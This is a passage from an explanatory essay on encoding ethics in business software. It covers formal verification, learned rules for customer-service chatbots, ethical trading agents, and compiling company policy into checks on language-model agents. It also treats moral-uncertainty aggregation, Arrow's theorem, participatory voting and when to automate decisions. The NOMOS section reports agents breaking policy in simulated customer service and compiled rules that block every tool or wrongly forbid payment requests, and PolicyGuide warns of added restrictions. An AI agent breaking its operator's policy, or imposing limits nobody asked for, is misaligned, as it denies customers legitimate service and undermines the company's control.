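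The journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), says that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner overlooked the people in a field, ETHAN could land there without contradicting the proof. In the original scenarios, the researchers wrote the planner's answers in advance.

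The ranks can also be wrong. In a third scenario, the brakes fail on the runway, and the aircraft should turn left into the runway lights rather than hit a member of staff or a manned aircraft. The published code numbers these rules in reverse, so hitting the manned aircraft has the lowest rank. By ETHAN's definition, the aircraft would go straight on and risk hitting it. This is probably a slip in the printed code, since the text gives the right ranks and reports a left turn. A check that compared the choice only with the stored ranks would miss the mistake, but a property that named the rules, like the four in the proof, would catch it.

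### A house that would not evacuate

A rule can also be wrong without its developers noticing. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home in which a fire breaks out in the dark. The home can switch on the lights and start an evacuation. Its program followed the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology that, among other conditions, forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The developers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. People needed the lights to get out, so switching them on counted as a bad means to a good end, and the home did not start the evacuation.

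Each entry in this model looks sensible, and Dennis and Fisher think that many people asked to approve it would have missed the problem. The same condition could exclude offer A, if its high price harms shareholders but also pays for the safe factory. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend checking both that the program follows its ethical theory correctly and that it does the right thing in specific scenarios. For the smart home, the second check was whether it evacuated in every fire, by day or night. A purchasing department could check that offer D never wins, whatever its price.

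### Learning rules from customer-service dialogues

Codes of ethics for customer service require honesty or fidelity but don't specify which answers are dishonest. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) proposes a chatbot that starts with a few rules from the company's code, such as a ban on incorrect information, and learns more detailed ones. A trainer enters example dialogues and labels the answers as ethical or unethical. Inductive logic programming then generates answer set programming rules that fit the labels.

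The paper shows how the rules change with each example:

1. The chatbot calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence. The trainer labels this unethical, and the program forms the far too broad rule that every answer is unethical.
2. The trainer accepts an answer that has supporting evidence. The program narrows the rule to answers without such evidence.
3. The chatbot tells a customer that they will get fat without the product. The trainer labels this unethical because it exploits emotions and spreads a false belief. The existing rule does not change.
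4. The trainer accepts an answer that appeals to emotions but spreads no false belief. The program adds a rule against answers that spread false beliefs.

At this point, the chatbot could frighten customers with true statements. The researchers also consider it unethical to manipulate customers through fear, so the trainer would have to supply an example of that too.

Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues (2021), in *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues*, built a prototype that monitors a human or artificial customer-service agent. One component extracts the answer from the chat, another translates it into logic, and a third evaluates it and gives its reasons. The system then notifies the customer-service agent of any violation. If no rule covers the answer, a human supervisor labels it and the program learns a new rule. One of its learned rules is:

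```
unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V).
```

An answer is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan and nothing shows that the slogan is relevant. In the example, a customer asks about a product's features and learns that it is environmentally friendly. The program has no information about the slogan's relevance, so it classifies the answer as unethical. It drops this classification if someone adds that the slogan is relevant. This default seems too harsh, since low environmental impact is a feature many customers would want to know about.

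The researchers tested the prototype on a very small set of examples and said it needed substantial improvement before it was ready for market. Its translator could handle only simple sentences. Neither paper reports how often the learned rules judged new conversations correctly, and the 2019 paper left testing in a real chat to future work.

### Share traders with an ethical policy

*Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, by Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, describes software agents that decide which shares to buy or sell. Each agent works out which orders are possible, which are desirable for profit, and which are moral or immoral according to its values. It then applies ethical principles in order of preference. Under one principle, it is right to carry out an order that is possible, desirable and not immoral. When they can, the agents follow a stricter principle that also requires the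 order to be positively moral.

The values included promoting renewable energy and fighting climate change. Trading shares in EDF, a French producer of nuclear energy, counted as contrary to the first and in line with the second, so it was both immoral and moral. Every principle required that an order not be immoral, so conflict with one value was enough to block it.

The researchers ran a simulated market with two ethical agents, eight agents that only sought profit and ten random traders per share. Each started with a portfolio worth about €500. The paper shows the portfolio of one ethical agent, whose holding of EDF shares never changed. The agent traded mostly in Legrand, an electrical equipment company with an environmental label, because this was the only share whose trades counted as moral.

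The agents followed their rules, but these rules would not suit an ethical investor. A ban on trading EDF also prevents an agent from selling EDF shares it already owns. If an agent repeatedly buys and sells Legrand shares, the rules count each trade as a moral action, although this does little for the environment. Both problems arise because the rules evaluate orders, while an investor would probably care more about what the portfolio contains.

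In this experiment, the agents judged only their own orders, and the researchers had not measured what the ethical rules cost in profit or how they affected the market. *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* later described a proof of concept for asset management in which each agent judges the other traders' ethical behaviour and uses those judgements to decide whom to trust. Cointe (2017) explains in *Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l’éthique* that an agent sorts another agent's actions over a period into those that conform to an ethical standard and those that do not. The judging agent uses its own knowledge and rules, so it may condemn a trader who simply had different information.

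### Compiling company policy for language-model agents

Developers usually give rules to a language-model agent by including the policy in its instructions, which does not guarantee that it complies. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 instead turn the policy into a separate program that checks each action before it takes effect. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) write the policy in Datalog, a logical language for querying databases. One of their rules denies a protected action if no approval is recorded. A rule that denies an action overrides any rule that allows it, and if no rule applies, the system uses a default set by the company.

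*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) examines what goes wrong when a language model translates a policy into rules. Its system splits the policy into clauses, and a language model turns each clause into candidate rules, using a fixed list of conditions. The model does this five times, and the system keeps only the candidates that appear in a majority of runs. Ordinary code checks whether each rule can work with the agent's tools. For example, the clause that basic economy flights cannot be modified becomes a rule that blocks the flight-change tool for basic economy bookings.

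The checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline policy and 7 of 53 for a retail policy. One defective retail rule blocked every tool, including the tools for identifying customers, until the customer had been identified, so no conversation could have progressed. Other rules would have required the customer's confirmation just to look up a flight.

The researchers then tested the surviving rules in simulated customer service with a small open model, gemma-4-26B. They counted violations using a separate set of rules they had written by hand.

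| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke policy, without the rules | 66.3% | 30.8% |
| Changes that broke policy, with the rules | 2.6% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed, without the rules | 39.2% | 52.4% |
| Tasks completed, with the rules | 47.6% | 50.2% |

Neither difference in completed tasks is statistically significant, although the airline agent succeeded significantly more consistently over two to four attempts. The violation rates without the rules fall to 36.8% and 13.6% if the policy is read as allowing one confirmation from the customer to cover several announced changes. The reduction is large under either reading, though a stronger model might break fewer rules to begin with.

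In retail, 21 of the 40 remaining violations concerned two clauses missing from the compiled rules, one of them about which card may receive a refund. Compiled rules cannot prevent violations of clauses that the translation leaves out.

A rule can also pass every structural check and still misrepresent the policy it came from. A telecoms policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The system turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is the only time such a request makes sense. Yu and colleagues found the error by applying the rules to recorded conversations, where the ban would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful cases. An agent cannot depart from a faulty rule that blocks its actions, so a person has to find and correct the rule.

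Missing information matters here for the same reason as in answer set programming. A rule that forbids an action under some condition allows the action if nobody has recorded that the condition holds, whereas a rule that requires something first, such as the customer's consent, blocks the action until the requirement is recorded as met. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer the second form for confirmations. They accept facts only from the customer's messages and tool results, so the agent cannot satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer agreed.

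Other systems rely more heavily on mathematical methods. *ActGov* (2026) uses a solver to search for gaps and conflicts between rules before deployment. *VeriGuard* (2025) generates code from a plain-language request and verifies the code against formal conditions. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a formal specification of a rule, such as which account may receive a refund. It also writes code with a computer-checked proof that the code meets the specification. The proof does not show that the specification matches the company's policy. Palumbo and colleagues likewise limit their guarantee to policies that faithfully express what the user intended.

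Most of these systems block actions, but a policy may also require them. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a car assistant that must close any window open by more than 20% when it turns on the air conditioning. If the four windows are open by 25%, 100%, 0% and 10%, the program derives obligations to close the first two, which are the driver's and the passenger's.

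*PolicyGuide* (2026) uses a language model to check compliance and calls itself "a probabilistic aid for policy adherence, not a guarantee". It warns that the generated workflows can reproduce errors in the policy or add restrictions not in the policy. It recommends that the people responsible for the policy review the workflows.

The packaging company could write its floor into the code as a precondition, so that the agent can place an order only if every stakeholder has a stored score of at least −2. The software would reject an order without scores. But if the scorer had given B's workers −2 instead of −3, the order would go through, even if someone had carefully verified the code.

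## When ethical theories or stakeholders disagree

Two managers can agree on every score in the packaging case and still rank the offers in opposite orders if one accepts the stockholder theory and the other the social contract theory. A single manager may also be unsure which theory is right, a problem philosophers call moral uncertainty. In *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, Rautenbach and Keet (2020) found that existing designs for ethical software used one theory at most, so a program would act against the views of everyone who held another. They designed a format that stores a person's or a company's theory in a few kilobytes, so a program can easily switch theories. As with MARS, someone still has to choose the theory for each case.

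### Three theories as three sets of weights

The example below simplifies each business theory to a set of weights for shareholders, customers, workers and the community, in that order. No theorist has proposed these numbers, and they leave out each theory's prohibitions. The example also switches off the company's floor, so B remains an option. Each theory's credence is how likely management thinks it is to be right.

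| Theory | Weights | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholder | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| Stakeholder | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Social contract | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.7 | −0.7 | 0.5 |

B is best under the first two theories and A under the third. C comes second under all three.

### Following the likeliest theory

The simplest method is to act on the theory with the highest credence. Here that is the social contract theory, so the method selects A. The philosopher Edward Gracely recommended this method because he thought it meaningless to compare an action's importance across rival theories.

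MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object that the result depends on how one counts theories. If the company entered the welfare and justice components of the social contract theory as two theories with a credence of 0.25 each, the stakeholder theory would become the most likely, at 0.3, and B would win without anyone having changed their mind. The company could avoid this problem by choosing the option most likely to be best, since this method adds up the credences of theories that agree, but A and B would then tie at 0.5.

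Both methods also ignore how much is at stake. In one of the book's examples, Susan can give a drug to a human, give it to a chimpanzee or split it between them. She is unsure whether the chimpanzee's welfare matters morally. Giving the whole drug to either one is right under one view and extremely wrong under the other, while splitting it is slightly wrong under both. MacAskill and colleagues think she should split it, even though she is certain this is not the best option. C is a similar compromise, and a program that always follows one of the three theories cannot choose it.

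### Maximising expected value

MacAskill and colleagues instead recommend multiplying each theory's value for an option by the credence in that theory and adding up the results, provided that the values are comparable:

- A: 0.2 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.7 = 0.89
- B: 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.5 × (−0.7) = 0.81
- C: 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.95

C wins narrowly. The argument for this method is that people should treat doubt about ethics like doubt about facts, for which expected value is the standard approach. It makes sense to assign a probability to a moral theory even if the theory is necessarily true or necessarily false. A claim about the thousandth digit of π is also necessarily true or necessarily false, but someone who hasn't worked out the digit should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is 7.

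People also can't always tell which kind of doubt they have. A buyer may wonder whether the workers at B's factory have accepted the danger in return for their wages. The doubt could be about what the workers know or about what counts as acceptance, and it would be strange if the right purchase depended on which.

In the packaging case, the calculation amounts to averaging the three sets of weights, which gives 0.37 for shareholders, 0.19 for customers, 0.21 for workers and 0.23 for the community. A single weighted sum with these weights gives the same totals. The company therefore still has to choose weights under moral uncertainty, and it also has to choose the credences. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) defines a credence as the degree of belief of the agent or its designer, and assumes that it is fixed. In purchasing software, a developer's opinion of the stockholder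 theory could therefore affect every contract.

### The missing common unit

The most serious objection to expected value is that different theories share no common unit. The totals in the table look comparable only because the example calculates them all from the same scores. Suppose someone multiplies the stockholder theory's totals by a factor k. The theory still ranks the offers in the same order, with the same relative gaps, but the winner can change:

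- below k = 0.9, A wins;
- between 0.9 and 1.35, C wins;
- above 1.35, B wins.

Neither the stockholder theory nor the social contract theory determines k. According to MacAskill and colleagues, the philosopher Derek Parfit called this problem "fatal" for this kind of method. They argue that comparisons between theories are often meaningful, but concede that some are not. A rights-based theory may forbid killing one person to save fifty, while utilitarianism requires it, and there is no intuitive answer as to which theory makes the choice more important. Other theories, perhaps including Kant's, only rank actions, without measuring how much worse one is than another.

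The choice of unit also affects how much influence a theory has. The stockholder theory's totals span 5 points because it puts all its weight on one group, while the stakeholder theory's totals span only 0.4 because it averages over four groups. Multiplying by the credences gives spreads of 1.0 and 0.12, so the stockholder theory, which management believes least, has about eight times the influence of the stakeholder theory. If the company dropped the stockholder theory and scaled up the other credences, A would beat C by 1.36 to 0.69. *Accounting for Context* (2026) calls an outcome fanatical if a theory with low credence has an outsized effect on it.

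Engineers often deal with missing units by rescaling. Upreti and colleagues rescale the matrices that hold a program's ethical priorities so that the smallest entry is 0 and the largest is 1. If the company does the same with each theory's totals, C gets 0.52 and A and B each get 0.50. This assumes that the gap between the best and worst options matters equally under every theory in every decision, whether the decision concerns a dangerous factory or the colour of the boxes. The result also depends on which other offers are present, as it does in the full analytic hierarchy process. If the floor removes B, A and C tie at 0.50.

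### Letting the theories vote

Where theories only rank the options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda count, a voting method. Each theory gives an option one point for every option it ranks lower. The program multiplies the points by the credences and adds them up:

- A: 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1
- B: 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1
- C: 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

This is an exact tie. If the credence in the social contract theory were slightly higher, A would win, and if it were slightly lower, B would. C would always get 1 point.

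The method does better in the book's case of a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent but fears a deadly riot after an acquittal. The judge has 35% credence in a theory that ranks conviction first, then a retrial, then acquittal. A second theory, at 34%, ranks a retrial first and conviction last, and a third, at 31%, ranks acquittal first and conviction last. Following the most likely theory means convicting an innocent person. The Borda count favours the retrial, with 1.34 points against 0.96 for acquittal and 0.70 for conviction, and that choice seems much more sensible.

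Under the Borda count, any of the three packaging suppliers could break the tie in its own favour by submitting a second offer that every theory ranks just below its first. If A did so, its original offer would get 2 points, B and C would get 1.5 each, and A's second offer would get 1. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how one counts the options. A company that uses it should therefore accept only one offer per supplier and check for suppliers with the same owner.

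Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that the Borda count implicitly turns rankings into quantities by treating every step in a ranking as the same size. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, shows that a person who follows the theory they find most likely can make a series of choices that has lower expected moral value than the opposite choices, according to every theory they find at all credible. The same problem affects the Borda count and other methods that avoid comparing values between theories.

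Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. Their preferred version uses proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If all ten delegates voted for their theory's favourite option, A and B would each have a 50% chance of winning. By the stockholder theory, C is worth 2 and this gamble is worth 1.5 on average. By each of the other two theories, C and the gamble are worth the same. The delegates could therefore agree on C without comparing units across theories. However, purchasing software would have to simulate the bargaining, which is harder to audit than a sum.

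### Arrow's theorem

The same methods work if people replace the theories and voting power replaces credence. A majority vote on each pair of options seems the obvious choice, but it can go round in circles. MacAskill and colleagues describe a sales manager, Jason, who has to choose between a single mother with no other prospects, a well-qualified graduate from a privileged background, and a young black man from a poor background who has other job options. Suppose that Jason's three moral views are three groups of voters:

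- 30% rank the mother first, then the graduate, then the young man.
- 30% rank the graduate first, then the young man, then the mother.
- 40% rank the young man first, then the mother, then the graduate.

The mother beats the graduate by 70% to 30%, the graduate beats the young man by 60% to 40%, and the young man beats the mother by 70% to 30%. Whoever Jason hires, a majority would have preferred somebody else.

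The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. In the usual modern version of his theorem, there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two. No rule that turns the voters' rankings into a group ranking can then meet all of these conditions:

1. It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. It produces a complete and consistent ranking, without circles or gaps.
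3. If every voter ranks one option above another, the group does too.
4. The group's order of two options depends only on how the voters order those two.
5. No single voter's ranking always decides the result.

Every practical method that uses only rankings therefore gives up at least one condition.

| Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Following the likeliest theory or one manager | Condition 5, because one ranking always decides |
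| Majority vote on each pair | Condition 2, because the result can be circular |
| Borda count | Condition 4, because a third offer can change the order of two others |
| Ranking a pair only if all voters agree | Condition 2, because most pairs may stay unranked |
| Majority vote, limited to voters whose rankings fit a single line | Condition 1, because other rankings are not allowed |

The last method suits some purchases. If every voter has a favourite point on a line from cheap to expensive, and likes offers less the further they are from it, majority votes can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The three theories fit this pattern when the offers are ordered B, C, A, although their credences are still split evenly on every pair.

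Maximising expected value isn't in the table because it uses the sizes of differences as well as rankings. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, but it needs the common unit that theories, and perhaps people, don't share. Of the methods that use only rankings, the Borda count is a reasonable choice for a company that can control who submits offers, because it always gives a usable result and people find it easy to understand.

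### Voting on food deliveries

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, passes on surplus food from shops and other donors. Its dispatchers choose a recipient, such as a food pantry, and volunteers drive the food there. The dispatchers often chose convenient recipients, and 20% of the organisations got 70% of the donations. Giving more to poorer areas could mean longer drives for the volunteers.

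In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had people involved in a food donation project build models of their own views, which then voted on each delivery. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) had already used such an approach for dilemmas involving self-driving cars. The food project's 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six people from donor organisations. The study ran for a year, and 15 participants completed all the individual sessions.

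Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two randomly generated recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in travel time, poverty rate, time since the last donation and several other factors. A program used the answers to estimate how much weight the participant gave each factor. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules. When they compared these rules with the model based on their answers, ten preferred the model and five preferred their own rules.

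For each donation, every model ranked all the possible recipients, and the Borda count combined the rankings. All but one participant thought the groups should have different voting power. According to *WeBuildAI*, their proposals averaged 46% for staff, 24% for recipient organisations, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. The researchers divided each group's votes equally among its members, so each staff member had about 15 votes out of 100 and each representative of a recipient organisation had 3.

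The researchers tested the system on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all. The index was 68 for the dispatchers' decisions and 42 for the system's. With the system, the median poverty rate in the recipients' areas was 21.6% rather than 18.3%, and the median distance was 5.5 miles rather than 6.15. In this test, the system was both fairer and more efficient than the dispatchers.

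However, these donations were simulated, so nobody had to accept or deliver them. The system accounted for opening hours and types of food, but the dispatchers may have had other good reasons for avoiding a recipient. The test also doesn't show that voting caused the improvement. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, and a simple formula written by the staff might have done as well as the 23 models.

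The participants said that being involved made the system seem fairer. One volunteer, though, trusted the organisation less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food. The staff learned that they had overestimated how much some volunteers cared about travel time. A packaging company could also learn from such models where it has misjudged its stakeholders' priorities, even if it never let the models vote on decisions.

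The researchers planned to deploy the system, but the tool later made public is simpler. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes Suggested Nonprofits, which grew out of a partnership with Lee and another researcher. The tool removes recipients that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest by factors such as distance and time since the last donation. The description doesn't mention voting models. In *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge reports that deliveries to the recipients with the fewest have doubled since the launch, and stresses that people still make the decisions. Ridge works for Food Rescue Hero and gives no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the increase is due to the tool.

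UT Austin's *Current Projects* lists ongoing work to extend the voting framework to more organisations. In another of its projects, people built personal models of admissions decisions and used them as a basis for discussion. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) mentions the framework's Borda vote as one way to govern AI systems built from many contributors' models, but does not implement it.

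### Who votes, and with how many votes

The people who ate the food had no vote, though Lee and colleagues intended to include them later. The researchers explain that these people generally knew nothing about how the deliveries worked and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, so staff from the recipient organisations represented them. A packaging company would have the same difficulty including the workers at B's factory, whom it has never met.

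Leaving out the workers at risk could change which offer wins the contract. Suppose each stakeholder group ranks the offers by its own scores, with voting power of 0.4 for shareholders, 0.3 for customers, 0.2 for workers and 0.1 for the community. Under the Borda count, A wins with 1.2 points to B's 1.1 and C's 0.7. If the company cannot reach the workers, and their voting power is divided among the other groups in proportion to their own, the dangerous factory, B, wins with 1.375 points to A's 1.0.

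Someone also has to decide how much voting power each group gets. The food project left this to the participants, who gave nearly half to the staff, who ran the service and knew most about it. People affected by a commercial purchase might give the buyer a smaller share. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a citizens' committee that allocates a budget. Its members vote online on how much of the money should follow individual votes, how much should go to broader fields they have defined, and how much each field should count. Such a vote needs its own voting rules. One vote per person is the natural starting point, but it favours whichever group sends the most people.

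Voters may also misstate their views to get the result they want. Lee and colleagues considered this unlikely in the food project because each model is used in many unpredictable decisions. A company lacks that protection if it collects rankings for a single contract and everyone knows the offers. The participants in the food project also largely agreed, since all of them considered both distance and need, and the researchers had not tested the method on a polarised group.

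### Offers that may be incomparable

All these methods assume that any two offers are comparable. Some philosophers hold that certain options are not, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. The usual argument relies on a small improvement to one option. Suppose a buyer can't say whether A, with its local jobs, is better than B, with its large saving. If the two were exactly equal, a €10 discount on A should make A better. If the buyer still can't decide, the offers were probably not equal.

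Others reply that the buyer doesn't know which offer is better, or that "better" is too vague to settle the case. MacAskill and colleagues discuss pleasure and self-realisation, which the philosopher James Hudson listed as values that nobody can compare. They point out that a person unsure which of the two matters should clearly prefer a life with nearly all of both to one with all of one and almost none of the other. Some trade-offs between the two values are therefore clear, though close cases could still be incomparable.

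A program that computes one total per offer cannot represent incomparability, because two totals are either equal or one is larger. The tie in the Borda count isn't evidence of incomparability either. The tie would remain after a small discount on A, but only because Borda scores don't change unless the rankings do.

A company that allows for incomparability could store several acceptable sets of weights and rank one offer above another only if the first scores higher under every set. With the weights of the three theories, the program would leave A, B and C unranked, because their order under the social contract theory is the exact reverse of their order under the other two theories. It could still discard a fourth offer that scored below C under every theory and pass the remaining three to a person.

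## Which decisions the software may take alone

With scores, weights and a floor, the packaging software could award the contract to C without asking anyone. Some philosophers would object because they think nobody can write down good ethical judgement as rules. If they are right, the software will sooner or later follow its rules correctly and still make a decision that the people who wrote those rules consider wrong.

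### McDowell's argument against a moral code

McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that a kind person notices what a situation requires. Usually this means attending to people's feelings, but sometimes the important fact is that someone else has a right, and sparing feelings would then be wrong. Kindness therefore requires a sense of fairness too. McDowell extends this reasoning to all the virtues and concludes that virtue is a single, complex sensitivity.

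He finds it implausible that a set of principles could capture this sensitivity. However carefully people drew up a code, cases would arise in which applying it mechanically struck them as wrong. They need not have changed their minds, because their view never fitted a formula. Ranking concerns in advance fails for the same reason. Someone who misses a party to comfort a friend does so because they see the friend's trouble as what matters most on that occasion.

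McDowell expects people to resist this conclusion because they assume that consistent behaviour must come from a rule. He answers with an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A person adds 2 correctly up to 1000 but then continues with 1004 and 1008, so the earlier steps did not guarantee the later ones. According to McDowell, people continue in the same way because they share a sense of what counts as the same, and ethical judgement can depend on that sense without being irrational.

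Interpreting words is harder for software than arithmetic. A company can test whether its program adds correctly, but a rule against unsafe factories works only if someone recognises which factories are unsafe in the intended sense.

McDowell also denies that a virtuous person always weighs reasons. When courage requires someone to stay, the danger stops counting as a reason to leave. He calls this silencing. The sanctions check has a similar effect on offer D, whose low price never enters the sum. But the company decided in advance which facts would exclude an offer, whereas McDowell thinks that depends on the case.

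### Dancy's particularism

Dancy's objection to fixed weights is part of a broader view called particularism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he argues that moral thought does not depend on principles, which are at best crutches. He distinguishes two kinds of principle. An absolute principle makes every action of a certain type wrong overall. A contributory principle makes a feature always count for or against an action, although other features may outweigh it. In purchasing software, a floor resembles an absolute principle and a weight resembles a contributory one.

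He objects to absolute principles because two of them cannot conflict unless one is false, yet real situations often contain moral reasons on both sides. He also offers counterexamples to contributory principles. For example, wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that doesn't make the act any better.

Dancy thinks experience can be useful. A buyer who found that local jobs mattered in one contract has good reason to check whether they matter in the next, but would be wrong to conclude that they must.

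### Replies in defence of principles

The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply that reasons can vary with context and still follow rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives an example from Immanuel Kant. On one reading, promoting someone's happiness counts in favour of an action if it is consistent with Kant's supreme moral principle, and otherwise does not count at all. The rule that rejects unsafe factories unless they are improving has the same structure.

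Dancy objects that such exceptions have no obvious end. For example, a promise is a reason to act unless the promised act is immoral, the promiser was under duress, and so on. McKeever and Ridge answer that some people judge new cases reliably, which would be hard to explain unless only a limited number of considerations mattered and only a limited number of conditions could cancel or change them. Critics think this overestimates moral wisdom, which may fail in entirely new circumstances.

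In *Ethics without reasons*, Crisp (2007) finds it hard to see some principles as anything but invariant, such as the principle that causing an animal to suffer always counts against an action. Danger to workers plausibly always counts against an action too. If so, the company can safely give workers' safety a positive weight in every contract, although the size of that weight remains open.

Another reply is that principles that explain why something is right differ from principles that guide people. "Buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market but is poor advice, while "have a diversified portfolio" is useful. Company rules only need to be good guides, so they can be worth having even if no principle without exceptions explains which contracts are right.

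Rules also protect against special pleading, in which people interpret their duties in their own favour without noticing. A floor that the board sets in January makes it harder for a manager to talk themselves into offer B in June. Dancy recommends looking at the case again, as closely as possible. His opponents doubt that this helps much, and they are probably right about a busy manager with a savings target.

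Principles may also make people more predictable. A review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts Gerry, who is predictable because he accepts a set of principles, with Patty, who is predictable because she reliably assesses the reasons in each case. The difference matters to suppliers, who can read a company's rules before they bid but cannot look up how someone like Patty would decide.

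### Judgement learned from cases

*Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, points out that developers may not need to write down moral principles, since a machine-learning system can infer its own from examples. Language models have made this argument more convincing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, a model whose answers to moral dilemmas many people found intuitive, although critics objected that its data represented too narrow a range of people.

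The same survey reports that larger models come close to average human preferences in the Moral Machine experiment, a set of dilemmas about self-driving cars. But the models choose almost deterministically, whereas people's preferences vary in strength. Such a model might handle a decision about a supplier that no rule covers, but its apparent certainty would be a poor guide to whether the decision was close. A company should therefore not rely on the model's confidence to decide when a person takes over.

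### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that whoever kills in war must do so for the right reasons. They think a machine cannot, even if it always makes the right choice, because it lacks the attitudes involved in treating something as a reason. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier, who cannot appreciate moral reasons. They do not propose an absolute ban on such machines, since a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh the objection.

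Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates the opposing view with a soldier who has sound moral judgement but selects the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine that does so 5% of the time. Critics of the objection would use the machine. The post also distinguishes mistakes about facts, in moral judgement and in carrying out a decision. Purchasing software could likewise misread an inspection report, give too little weight to workers or send the order to the wrong firm, and better motives would help only with the second of these.

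*A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (Jenkins and Purves, 2016) notes that many of the decisions people hand to machines distribute benefits and burdens, which makes business decisions part of this debate. A customer with a broken kettle needs a correct decision, a true explanation and access to someone who can change the result, but rarely needs the refund to come from a good motive. McDowell says that helping someone for the sake of one's reputation is not kindness, but a refund paid for that reason is still a full refund.

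Motives matter more in some other cases. An apology means little if it comes from something that cannot regret anything. A firm that has supplied packaging for twenty years may reasonably want a person to consider its case before it loses the contract. Motives also affect what happens when a policy fails. A clerk who cares about customers may notice that the refund policy has produced an absurd result, whereas a program that only matches the policy's wording will not. This difference hardly matters for routine refunds, but it can matter a great deal in a case nobody foresaw.

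### Routine and novel decisions

McDowell agrees with Aristotle that the best generalisations about conduct hold "only for the most part". Such generalisations are good enough for routine refunds if a person can correct the exceptions. On Dancy's more demanding view, a case that resembles earlier ones may still differ in the one respect that matters, so someone should regularly check that cases treated as routine are routine.

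McKeever and Ridge's view allows more automation, since it implies that the exceptions follow patterns too. But people may not have formulated those patterns yet, so the view does not justify letting software make novel decisions using today's rules. Purves and colleagues' argument matters most when a decision could gravely harm someone, and very little for minor purchases such as a replacement kettle.

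A company can therefore automate some decisions without settling the philosophical dispute. Under all of these positions, it has a reason to involve people in novel decisions with serious consequences, but no good reason to have a person approve every €30 refund. The positions differ mainly on cases in between, such as the packaging contract.

### Sorting decisions before automating them

In *A Decision-Making Model for Ethical (Ro)bots*, Alaieri and Vellino distinguish three levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, people control every stage of a decision. At the middle level, the program does most of the decision-making but may need a person to accept its choice. At the highest level, it collects information, compares alternatives and acts alone. A company can use all three, choosing a level for each decision based on its stakes, reversibility, frequency and novelty.

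| Decision | Stakes | Reversible | Frequency | Novelty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €30 refund under a clear policy | Low | Easily | Daily | None | Software |
| Reorder under an existing contract | Low | Mostly | Weekly | Little | Software |
| One-year packaging contract | Medium | With difficulty | Yearly | Some | Software, unless a trigger applies |
| First contract in a country without factory inspections | High | Hardly | Rarely | Great | Person |

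The software should send a decision to a person if the stakes are high, the effect is irreversible or the situation is very new. Reviewing thousands of small decisions, such as refunds, is expensive, but a faulty rule can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. If it wrongly denies 10,000 customers a €30 refund each, they lose €300,000 in total. People should therefore review the rule itself and a random sample of its results.

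Alaieri and Vellino's model includes a filter that can reuse an earlier decision when similar conditions recur. Their delivery robot, for example, takes its previous route to a returning customer. A matching name is not enough to reuse a decision about a supplier, because the factory may have a new owner or a new accident record. The filter should compare the current facts with the old ones and start a fresh analysis if any relevant fact has changed.

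### Escalation triggers for the packaging contract

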